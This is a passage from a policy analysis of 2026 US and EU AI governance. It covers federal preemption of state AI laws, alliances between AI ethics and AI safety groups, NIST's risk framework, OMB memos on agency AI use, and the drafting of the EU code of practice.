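The sponsors and their critics disagree about which state laws the draft would preempt. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws, and names only two others that it would preempt, both from California. Roll Call pointed out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could displace all three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that Illinois's SB 315 would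 survive, but this seems to conflict with the sponsors' account.

| State law | What it does | Expected effect of the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | Disclosure and incident reports on catastrophic risk, with audits in Illinois | Replaced by federal rules, according to Trahan's office |
| AB 2013 (California) | Makes developers publish summaries of their training data | Displaced, according to Trahan's office |
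| SB 942 (California) | Makes large AI companies watermark synthetic images, audio and video | Partly displaced, according to Trahan's office |
| TRAIGA (Texas) | Among other things, bans developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes | Almost certainly displaced, according to Bullock |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | Gives people notice and explanations of automated decisions | Almost certainly displaced, according to Bullock |
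| Chatbot safety laws for children (Idaho and others) | Restrict how chatbots may treat minors | Uncertain, according to Bullock |
| Self-driving vehicle laws (Arkansas, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky) | Require vehicles to be able to obey traffic law and stop safely if they fail | At risk, according to the letter published by Demand Progress |
| Laws on digital replicas (Tennessee, California, Arkansas) | Protect people against unauthorised AI copies of themselves | At risk, according to the same letter |

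Bullock's entry for Colorado is debatable, because much of that law concerns what companies must tell people after a decision. But as the Future of Privacy Forum observed, many state laws regulate both developers and deployers in the same text, and a court would have to separate the two sets of duties.

The two camps stood to lose different things. The draft would have replaced the safety camp's three state laws with federal rules that were stronger in some ways. It offered little in exchange for the ethics camp's state laws beyond the layoff notices. It would have replaced California's mandatory watermarks with voluntary standards. It would probably also have stopped states from requiring bias testing, and it included no federal requirement for such testing.

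### Who signed the letter of 18 June

The signatories addressed the leaders of both parties in Congress. The largest were unions, including AFSCME, which represents public employees, SEIU, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers. Many others were children's safety groups, some of them run by bereaved parents. Musicians' associations, environmental groups and campaigns against human trafficking also signed. The list includes three prominent institutions from the ethics side: the AI Now Institute, Data & Society and the digital rights group Access Now. It also includes the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced systems.

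This was new for some of them, since few groups from either camp had registered support for the other's bills in California. The letter also covered both camps' fears: chatbots that pushed minors towards suicide, deepfakes of women and girls, cyberattacks on infrastructure, biological weapons, and bias in hiring and medical care. The groups did not have to rank these dangers, since they demanded only that Congress reject the draft.

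They conceded that parts of the draft were worth having, including more transparency from the largest developers and federal power to write rules on audits. But they argued that Congress could pass these without banning state laws. They wanted a strong federal floor that states could build on.

The two camps are unevenly represented among the letter's signatories. The Alliance for Secure AI is the only well-known safety group. Organisations that had already supported both of California's 2025 bills did more to connect the camps. Five of those seven organisations signed the letter, if SEIU's national body and TechEquity count as the same organisations as their California affiliates. The other three are Economic Security California Action, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, and Common Sense Media.

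Several organisations that might have been expected to sign did not: the Future of Life Institute, Encode, ControlAI (which campaigns against superintelligence), EPIC and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights. EPIC and the Leadership Conference still opposed preemption. EPIC had fought it for months, and the Leadership Conference opposed it in the civil rights letter of 16 July. Encode's absence is more interesting, because it had sponsored one of the laws at stake.

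Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran its own campaign. Its president, the former congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" and complained that the draft turned the floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI had also begun running advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state laws. The signatories of the June letter cited ARI's work in a footnote, so the two groups knew of each other, but they did not sign the same text.

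### Would safety groups take the deal?

Safety groups found more to like in the draft than most of its opponents did. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised its bipartisan sponsors and its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He also defended the licensed auditors, which the industry group NetChoice attacked as a threat to trade secrets. But he told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that state laws did far more for children and consumers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft gave up child safety, civil rights and consumer laws "for nothing in return". Both organisations signed the June letter despite their different views of the draft.

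Bullock called the draft the best federal plan for frontier AI so far and explained how it could do what states could not. Under Illinois's law, developers pay their own auditors. Bullock expected the auditors to compete for business by being lenient, and he doubted that Illinois had the staff to stop them. A federal office could license auditors and withdraw the licences of those who approved everything. California's law sets no minimum standard for safety frameworks, and the Commerce Department could set one. Bullock cited Elon Musk's xAI as a company that had published a thin framework.

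The offer became more tempting on 12 June, when the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock took this as evidence that the government would regulate dangerous models with or without a statute, and that without one it would improvise.

He still judged the draft worse than nothing, because it would have blocked the stricter laws he expected states to pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks grew. It also needlessly antagonized the powerful supporters of child safety laws by threatening those laws without offering children any federal protection. He disliked its weak whistleblower clause too, which protected only employees who reported a breach of federal law, even though legal conduct might be just as dangerous.

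He wrote that an "overwhelming majority" of the AI safety community would probably support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly displaced only the three state frontier laws. He expected some other opponents, including child safety advocates, to do the same. This is one well-placed person's forecast, with no survey behind it, but it suggests that many safety advocates don't object to preemption as such and would trade their own state laws for better federal ones.

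Refusing to trade away other groups' laws is one of the small favours that distinguish allies from groups with separate priorities. Safety groups did refuse in June, but for mixed reasons. Bullock's were mostly about future frontier laws and political consequences, while Steinhauser named children and consumers. Neither Steinhauser nor Carson mentioned discrimination in their published comments on the draft.

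### A narrower bill and a new House

In July, Obernolte and Trahan partly tested this forecast by introducing the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which kept the rules for advanced models and narrowed the preemption. The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reports. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the companies that deploy AI. In *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, published by Trahan's office, the sponsors described a single national standard for catastrophic risk. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, credited researchers and civil society advocates with improving the June draft.

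ARI's tone changed with the new bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson welcomed the revisions and asked for more. He noted that the state laws would lose their force at once, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but the new bill's was permanent. The bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and let developers decide for themselves whether a risky model was worth releasing. Carson did not endorse the bill, but most of his complaints were about terms that an amendment could change, roughly as Bullock had predicted.

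One of Carson's objections bears directly on the ethics camp. He warned that loose drafting could extend the preemption from catastrophic risk to laws that protect patients and consumers. For example, if California revived AB 1018 with its original outside audits, the developer of a hiring model could argue that the state was imposing a new duty in auditing, one of the three forbidden areas. The ethics camp would then depend on a court to find that Congress meant only audits for catastrophic risk, or that the general exceptions covered the case.

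On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee considered several technology bills, and civil rights groups responded by saying what was missing. The Leadership Conference's *Civil Rights Advocates on Senate Commerce Committee Markup* lists eight organisations: the Leadership Conference's technology centre, Asian Americans Advancing Justice, the Hispanic Federation, the Lawyers' Committee, the National Action Network, the National Hispanic Media Coalition, the National Urban League and UnidosUS. They demanded an enforceable federal law that would make companies open about the AI they build and use, protect people's data and prevent discrimination. "Guardrails absent civil rights protections are not meaningful guardrails," they wrote. They cited a poll in which 75 per cent of respondents wanted companies to prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate.

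No safety group signed the August statement, which does not mention catastrophic risk or the preemption of state laws. UnidosUS and the National Action Network had both signed the June letter alongside the Alliance for Secure AI. Seven weeks later, they joined other civil rights groups in asking for a federal law of their own. A statement from a civil rights coalition would normally carry only civil rights signatures, and nobody has shown that safety groups were invited, so the contrast is less stark than it looks. Still, the August statement made many more demands than the June letter and had a much narrower range of signatories.

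The politics shifted again in November, with Democrats set to control the House from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a new summary of her bill that called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. On the same day Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, and give the government emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Maloy, a Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

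Both bills would now set the federal floor that the June signatories had asked for. A floor leads to disputes over which law is more protective. If a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but no audits, and the federal law allows 15 days but requires audits twice a year, either could be considered stricter. By the end of November neither bill had passed, and no federal statute preempted state AI laws.

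### Alliances that outlast a single bill

Some organisations have tried to build more permanent coalitions. The most ambitious text is *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which labour unions, conservative Christians, progressive groups and AI safety organisations issued in March. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), they wrote it over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute announced the declaration. Bannon endorsed it, as did the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

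The declaration has 33 principles. Some come directly from the safety camp, such as a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Others concern monopolies, children's attachment to chatbots, personal data and companies' liability for harm. Workers' concerns about losing their jobs to AI appear throughout the text, but none of the principles contains the word "discrimination" or "bias". A general principle that AI must be transparent and accountable is the closest the declaration comes to addressing hiring software that rejects applicants because of their race.

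This omission may help explain why some organisations did not endorse the declaration. Those that endorsed it include ControlAI, Encode, Pause AI and the Alliance for Secure AI from the safety side, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and TechEquity. AI Now, Data & Society, Access Now and the Leadership Conference are not among them. However, Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and now runs the Signal Foundation, endorsed the declaration as an individual. At least 17 organisations appear on both the declaration and the June letter, if sister organisations count as one.

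The Pro-Human AI Coalition is an organisation built on the same idea, with more than 50 members on four continents. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and plans to coordinate work on state, federal and international policy. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and the businessman Frank McCourt, and its members include ARI and the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, McCourt's Project Liberty, the philanthropic group Omidyar, the Canadian AI research institute Mila and the firm Ergo Impact. The committee includes no union or civil rights organisation, even though fairness is one of the coalition's stated aims.

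The ethics camp has its own network. Organisations including DAIR, Data & Society and EPIC signed the People's AI Action Plan, a response to the Trump administration's AI plan. The AI Now Institute's list of signatories does not include Encode or the Future of Life Institute. The Economic Security Project and the Demand Progress Education Fund signed both the People's AI Action Plan and the Pro-Human declaration. As in California, a few organisations take part in both networks, but the core members of each seldom do.

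Elections have produced a third kind of alliance. On 18 June, the day of the letter to Congress, a political fund called the Guardrails Alliance launched with money from technology workers, unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) describes it as an answer to Leading the Future, a far richer fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Blavity reported that the progressive organiser Shaunna Thomas, a founder of the Guardrails Alliance, spoke of stopping an "autocratic takeover" by the Trump administration and the technology sector.

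Its first contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Gage's guide records $395,000 from the Guardrails Alliance for Bores, part of a total of $21.3 million from groups that favour AI safety rules. A fund linked to Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Bores lost with 35 per cent of the vote to the winner's 39. Money from unions and from AI safety groups supported the same candidate, who was known for a law on frontier AI.

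### How much a common opponent explains

Gage still describes the ethics and safety camps as competing for regulators' attention, and finds "open wounds" from their earlier quarrels. The guide sorts AI politics into six factions and shows that they can mean different things by the same word. The safety camp uses "safety" to mean preventing extinction, while the ethics camp uses it to mean protection against bias and discrimination. "Accountability" can mean tests of a model or an antitrust case against its maker. A new faction, which Gage calls AI populists, cares less about what AI can do than about who has power over it. Factions with such different aims can readily unite against a ban on state laws because each has its own laws to protect.

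The pattern of support suggests that the coalition was mostly a response to the shared threat to state laws. It was widest in 2025, when the moratorium threatened nearly every state AI law, and still broad in June 2026, when the draft threatened many of them. After the sponsors narrowed the draft in July, a leading opponent stopped denouncing the bill and began negotiating over it. In August, civil rights groups set out their requests to Congress without safety groups joining them. If years of joint policy work had created the unity, it should have depended less on how many laws were in danger.

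Earlier cooperation on SB 53 also did not reliably predict who would sign the June letter. Economic Security California Action signed it, but the bill's other two sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, did not. The AI Now Institute signed despite having had no registered role in the SB 53 campaign.

But a common opponent cannot fully explain the alliance, because the two camps could only defend laws that had already been passed. Years of drafting in California, New York, Colorado and elsewhere meant that both had laws to lose at the same time. Policy work also produced the few organisations that knew both camps. TechEquity and the Economic Security groups appear in the California campaigns, the June letter and the Pro-Human declaration, and they had learned from SB 53 and AB 1018 what each camp needed from a law. The declaration also went beyond opposition by setting out 33 principles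 negotiated in person, although Aguirre presented the movement as a reaction to Silicon Valley and the principles left out discrimination.

The camps also have slightly different opponents. Many ethics groups oppose the AI industry as a whole, while safety advocates disagree about whether Anthropic is a hypocrite or their best hope. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a fund for candidates who support AI rules. Brad Carson, ARI's president, co-leads the fund. An ethics group that regards Anthropic's money as part of the problem has a reason to avoid working with Carson even when both oppose the same bill.

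The new Congress will show how much of the coalition remains when the threat of preemption recedes. If Trahan's bill does protect stronger state laws, most of the June signatories will lose their main objection to it. The sponsors of both floor bills have presented them as laws about frontier models, but civil rights groups have already rejected guardrails that leave out discrimination. Those groups may ask for a clause on biased hiring or lending software, as unions and artists might have done with SB 1047, and the sponsors may reply that it would lose Republican votes. Safety groups would then have to choose between supporting a frontier law they have wanted for years and delaying it for the sake of their allies.

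## Writing risk management standards and rules for government use of AI

Legislators have to decide which harms a law covers, and so far the ethics and safety camps have mostly ended up with separate laws. People who write a process standard can put that decision off. The standard sets out steps for an organisation to follow, such as naming someone responsible for a system, testing it and recording the results, but lets the organisation decide which dangers matter most. Both camps can therefore support it without giving way on priorities. The best-known American process standard for AI comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency.

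### How NIST wrote its framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary. According to its online edition, the agency spent 18 months on it, worked with more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government, and published the feedback it received. A process that depends on consensus among so many groups favours wording they can all accept. A bank and a civil rights group can agree that lenders should test their software for bias before they agree on how much bias is too much. The framework includes "safe" and "fair" among the qualities of trustworthy AI (NIST, 2023).

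NIST used a similar method for a 2024 supplement on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A public working group met online, and anyone could send the agency comments. But NIST limited the group to four subjects: how organisations govern AI, trace the origin of content, test systems before release and disclose incidents. It acknowledged that the resulting advice mostly concerned those four, so even an open process can leave out a subject that the organisers don't put on the agenda.

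### Four functions and no ranking

The framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Suppose a city housing office wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about repairs and benefits. Under "govern", the office decides who is responsible for the chatbot, trains the staff and settles how much risk it will accept. Under "map", it writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it and what could go wrong, such as bad advice to tenants who write in Spanish. Under "measure", it tests the answers in English and Spanish and notes any risks it cannot measure. Under "manage", it decides whether to reduce each of the most serious risks, transfer it (perhaps to an insurer), avoid it by dropping a feature, or accept it.

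The same steps would work for a laboratory worried that its model might output instructions for making a nerve agent, which is why a process standard suits both camps. But the framework tells organisations to start measuring with "the most significant AI risks", so somebody still has to rank them. NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be. One company may put the yearly chance of its model helping a terrorist at one in a thousand, and another at one in ten million. Both can follow the framework and still spend their money on different tests.

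NIST states that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". The law and computing scholars Friedler and Selbst (2025) point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that an organisation willing to accept a lot of risk can therefore follow the framework while doing little or nothing. The dispute over priorities then moves inside each organisation, where the ethics and safety camps may both lack a say.

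### Twelve risks in alphabetical order

The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is more specific. A profile applies the general framework to one technology or setting, and this one names twelve risks:

- information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- confabulation, meaning false statements that a system presents with confidence;
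- dangerous, violent or hateful content;
- loss of data privacy;
- environmental impacts;
- harmful bias, and outputs that are too uniform;
- poor interactions between people and AI, such as excessive trust or emotional attachment;
- damage to the integrity of information, including disinformation;
- threats to information security, including AI-assisted hacking;
- violations of intellectual property;
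- obscene or abusive content, including sexual images of children;
- problems with components and data from other suppliers.

Weapons information comes first and bias sixth only because NIST listed the risks alphabetically, with weapons under "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

NIST's choice of risks was less neutral than the order in which it listed them. It considered only risks for which it thought evidence existed, and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. That excluded the safety camp's greatest fear, the loss of human control over AI. Weapons information barely met the same standard of evidence. NIST reported recent research in which language models gave people planning a biological attack minimal help beyond what a search engine could offer, and it described the danger as one that might arise "in the future". By contrast, NIST could cite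 bias in existing products. Image generators showed too few women, people from racial minorities and disabled people when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges.

### Two risks, followed through the profile

In the profile, NIST suggests 212 actions and labels each with the risks it addresses. Thirty-one are labeled for weapons and 57 for bias. Fourteen actions have both labels, almost half of the weapons actions but a quarter of the bias actions. These numbers don't show which risk NIST took more seriously, since one action may take an afternoon and another several years.

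Before it builds a highly capable model, a developer worried about weapons should plan regular tests of what the model can do with dangerous information. It should involve national security professionals where the risk warrants it. It should then check that the model responds properly to requests for help with weapons and that users can't get around its safeguards. It should also take reasonable steps to find weapons information in its training data and remove it where appropriate. The developer needs a plan to halt development or withdraw the model from use if the risk is unacceptable.

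To test for bias, NIST suggests standard sets of test questions, including pairs of sentences that differ only in the gender of a pronoun. It also suggests that developers compare how well a system works for different groups, try vague prompts such as "leader" to see whom the system depicts, and talk directly to communities it might affect. Developers should also check the data for details that could stand in for race or sex, such as dialect. One suggested remedy is to rebalance the data, for example by giving more weight to examples from poorly represented groups.

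Some bias tests require a choice between conflicting ideas of fairness. NIST names several measures for businesses that use generative AI in decisions with categorical or numeric outcomes. One is demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates across groups. Another is equalized odds, which for tenant-screening software would mean accepting the same share of each group's reliable tenants and the same share of each group's unreliable ones.

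Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for flats, and 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would pay their rent reliably. Software that predicts this perfectly accepts only those applicants. It satisfies equalized odds, because in both groups it accepts every reliable applicant and no unreliable one, but it fails demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates. To accept 50 from each group, the landlord would have to turn away at least ten reliable applicants from the first and accept at least ten unreliable ones from the second. NIST recommends such measures "where appropriate" and doesn't choose between them. People may also agree on the size of a disparity but not on whether it is a harm, because they disagree about what to compare it with. NIST avoided part of this problem by using examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without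 AI.

The 14 shared actions mostly concern how the work is organised. They include setting levels of risk, arranging independent evaluations and re-examining a model before using it in a new field. A few could save effort. NIST suggests assessing training data for bias and weapons information, among other things, and one team could search the same files for both. But the reviewers would still need to be able to recognise both a dangerous protocol and a skewed sample. Another shared action calls for evaluators who have relevant expertise "and/or" represent the people concerned, so a developer could send a biologist to one exercise and a group of tenants to the other.

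Red teaming is also less of a shared procedure than Tokson and colleagues suggested. NIST distinguishes red teams of ordinary users, who bring their own experience and work best in large numbers, from teams of specialists in fields such as biotechnology, though it also allows a mixture of the two. A developer can run both kinds of test in the same week with the same software, but it has to recruit two sets of people, and their findings will be about different things.

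The labels can also separate risks that an action's wording covers together. NIST suggests protecting whistleblowers who report either a breach of relevant laws or a well-supported danger to public safety. An engineer who reports unlawful discrimination would fit the first description. Yet NIST's risk labels for this action include weapons and violent or hateful content but not bias. The new whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 also leaves out bias.

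So work on the two risks shares a schedule, some paperwork and perhaps a testing platform, but it mostly needs different people, tests and evidence.

### From two lists to one in the US government

Federal agencies have less freedom than companies because the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, can issue binding rules on how they use AI. Friedler and Selbst call such rules "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into steps that an agency can carry out and OMB can check. The rules have to be general enough to cover very different uses. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses in 2024, including detecting invasive bullfrogs and estimating veterans' risk of suicide.

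The first set of rules came largely from the ethics side. Friedler and Selbst trace these rules to a decade of work by civil rights groups, researchers and journalists, which led to the Biden White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Friedler helped write the blueprint and contributed to the rules, so she has a stake in how people judge them, but much of the argument relies on comparing published wording.

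In March 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, known as M-24-10, set up two categories of AI. "Rights-impacting" AI affected civil rights, equal opportunities or access to essential services. "Safety-impacting" AI affected human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Both had to meet a common set of requirements, and rights-impacting systems had to meet several more. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to bring a system into compliance or stop using it, although they could seek extensions and waivers.

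The Trump administration replaced these rules in April 2025 with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The memo combined the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies a year to adopt seven minimum practices. Fifteen types of use now count as high-impact unless an agency documents why a particular system does not. They include controlling traffic, helping design hazardous chemicals or biological agents, predicting crime, assessing immigrants and deciding who gets public housing.

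| Duty | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Both categories | All high-impact AI |
| Impact assessment | Both categories; agencies should not use AI unless the benefits meaningfully outweigh the risks | All high-impact AI; an official must sign to accept the risk |
| Independent review inside the agency | Both categories | All high-impact AI |
| Discrimination | Rights-impacting AI: compare results across groups, reduce harmful disparities, stop using AI for decisions if the agency can't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination | All high-impact AI: assess effects on civil rights and monitor for possible breaches of civil rights law |
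| Public involvement | Rights-impacting AI: consult affected communities | All high-impact AI: let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
| Human review or appeal | Rights-impacting AI | All high-impact AI, when appropriate |
| Telling people whom a decision harms | Rights-impacting AI | No general duty |
| Letting people opt out | Rights-impacting AI | Only in some pilot projects, when possible |

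Friedler and Selbst emphasise how much survived the change of government. The definition of AI stayed the same, the new high-impact category covers most of what the old ones did, and agencies must still stop using any system in it that doesn't meet the minimum practices. Two acts of Congress required OMB to issue guidance of this kind, which partly explains the continuity. On paper, the requirements for appeals and public feedback even expanded from rights-impacting systems to all high-impact systems, although the qualifiers "when appropriate" and "where appropriate" let agencies avoid them.

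The duties that disappeared had mostly protected individuals. If a woman lost her housing benefit because software wrongly flagged her as a fraud, the first memo would normally have required the agency to tell her about the AI's part in the decision. Under the second, she may be able to appeal, but she might never learn that software was involved, so she wouldn't know to ask for its error rate.

OMB also removed the words "equity" and "bias" from the text. The first memo had told agencies to reduce harmful bias whether or not it was illegal, whereas the second refers to breaches of civil rights law, and the administration no longer recognises disparate impact as a form of discrimination. An official could therefore find that software rejects Black applicants far more often than white ones and still conclude there is no violation to fix. Friedler and Selbst concede that some of the cuts may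 just be editing, since the new memo is about 5,000 words shorter, but they think OMB probably weakened the discrimination rules deliberately.

Enforcement depends heavily on each agency's chief AI officer, who can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The officer must report waivers to OMB, and the agency must normally publish a summary. But a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", so the person responsible for promoting AI also decides when to waive the safeguards. The Federation of American Scientists calls the 2025 approach more flexible and more dependent on agencies than its predecessor.

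"Safety" in these memos mostly means the ordinary safety of dams, vehicles and medical devices, so the merged category did not bring the two camps' concerns together. OMB does list outputs that "lower the barrier" to intentional harm as a source of risk, right after discriminatory outputs, which is close to the safety camp's fear of misuse. However, neither memo covers AI in national security systems, where critics of surveillance and people worried about AI weapons would both have wanted rules.

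### The instruction to remove terms

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 also told NIST to revise its framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026 NIST still described the revised version as "in progress", so the 2023 text remained current, with a notice about the instruction.

Some of the changes would be easy to make, such as those to the part of the framework where NIST asks organisations to prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when managing AI risks. The changes could be larger if NIST applied the same instruction to the generative AI profile, because it would have to rewrite much of the entry on information integrity, which covers misinformation and disinformation.

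The order does not mention bias, fairness or discrimination, so NIST could follow it and keep every bias test. Still, the three subjects it forbids all matter more to the ethics camp, and none concerns weapons or loss of control. Misinformation is a partial exception because Stix and Maas had seen rules against disinformation as common ground for both camps.

### European standards and fundamental rights

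The EU gives technical standards more legal force. Under the AI Act, a system that follows an officially recognised "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements which that standard covers. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) was given the job of writing these standards. It belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies. The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The committee missed the original deadline of April 2025.

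National bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR send experts to the JTC 21 working groups that write the drafts, then comment and vote on them. The work is slow and technical, and the experts or their employers generally bear the cost. A large technology company can pay someone to follow a draft for three years, while a small charity might struggle to send anyone to more than one meeting. Charities and unions can join their national committees or work through European organisations that EU law recognises, such as ANEC for consumers and the European Trade Union Confederation. These European organisations can attend meetings and propose wording, but they cannot vote on the final text. The Commission told the standards bodies to bring in expertise on fundamental rights.

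Those experts have a harder task than engineers writing a standard for kettles, who can set a maximum handle temperature that any laboratory can check. The AI Act aims to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety. Suppose hiring software shortlists 50 per cent of men and 42 per cent of women. A standard can require the maker to calculate and record the gap. But EU law sometimes allows an employer to use a practice that puts women at a disadvantage, if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Whether it is depends on the job and the alternatives, and in a dispute a court has to decide.

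The committee could set a limit, perhaps ten percentage points, but the makers of software with an eight-point gap would treat the limit as permission. Discrimination law would still apply, but a rejected woman would have to argue against an official-looking certificate. If the committee sets no limit, each company has to judge for itself whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", as the AI Act puts it. International standards offer limited help because they usually define risk in relation to an organisation's own objectives. A company may regard an unfair rejection as a small risk to its business even when the applicant loses her livelihood.

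Safety advocates have less reason to join these meetings because the EU handles their main concern, the most powerful general-purpose models, mainly through a separate code of practice. The standards requested from JTC 21 are for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring and education, which are the main concern of ethics advocates.

### Why a shared list is easy to split

Standards have produced wide agreement on measures such as an inventory of AI systems, a named official, a testing plan and an independent reviewer. An agency that already has these can address a new risk with less work than one starting from nothing. But NIST and OMB mostly list the concerns of the ethics and safety camps side by side.

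Canada's government has a tool that combines different harms into a single score. Officials who want to use an automated system answer questions about how much is at stake, whether a decision can be reversed and how it affects people's rights. The score determines how strict the safeguards must be and who has to approve the system. Friedler and Selbst observe that a single score encourages trade-offs, since officials can lower the total by taking precautions elsewhere. The tool's designers also have to decide how many points each harm is worth. If a similar tool covered both job discrimination and biological weapons, its designers would have to settle the argument over priorities, which they can avoid when they write a process standard.

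Listing concerns separately makes a standard easier to agree on, but it also makes individual concerns easier to remove. In 2025, OMB dropped the specific duties on discrimination and kept the general requirements for testing and monitoring. NIST could similarly delete all five actions listed under fairness and bias in its generative AI profile without changing any test for weapons information.

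## Which harms the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI counts

In March 2025 the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI removed discrimination from the list of risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. Weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of human control stayed on the list. The removal mattered because a developer has to test for a risk, and hold back a model that poses too much of it, only after identifying that risk. Under the final text, published that July, discrimination can count again, but a developer can still conclude that it does not.

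### Who wrote the code and whom it binds

The AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The code explains how companies can meet the act's duties. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced.

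Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but those that refuse must still obey the act and find another way to show that they do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) notes that even for signatories, following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing on 30 July 2025 and Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

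Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists expertise and no financial interest in the outcome among the selection criteria. Three of the groups worked on systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the group on technical safeguards and Marietje Schaake the group on governance. Bengio had signed the 2023 extinction statement, but he also led the International AI Safety Report, which covers bias and privacy as well as catastrophe.

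Close to 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part in drafting the code, according to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025). Two of these three critics belonged to the working groups, and the third had helped write the AI Act as a parliamentary staffer. Participants attended meetings and sent comments. The AI Office received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that would have to follow the code.

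### How the list changed

The European Commission published the first draft of the code in November 2024. It listed six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic, the last of which was "large-scale discrimination". It said signatories "may" identify others, such as mass surveillance. The chairs asked for advice on how to handle sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent.

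CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group in Brussels, replied that the chairs had ranked the risks backwards. They had put hacking and weapons at the top, despite little evidence that current models added much to either danger. Discrimination came last, although researchers had repeatedly found it in existing models. CDT feared that developers with few staff would spend their time on speculative threats. Its point about hacking is much weaker now, given the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, but its complaint about discrimination did not depend on that point.

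CDT also wanted to delete "large-scale" and "illegal" from the definition of discrimination. It argued that "large-scale" might lead developers to neglect small minorities, the people who most need protection. "Illegal" would exclude unfair treatment that EU law does not clearly forbid, such as treatment based on social or economic status. None of the other five risks was limited to illegal conduct.

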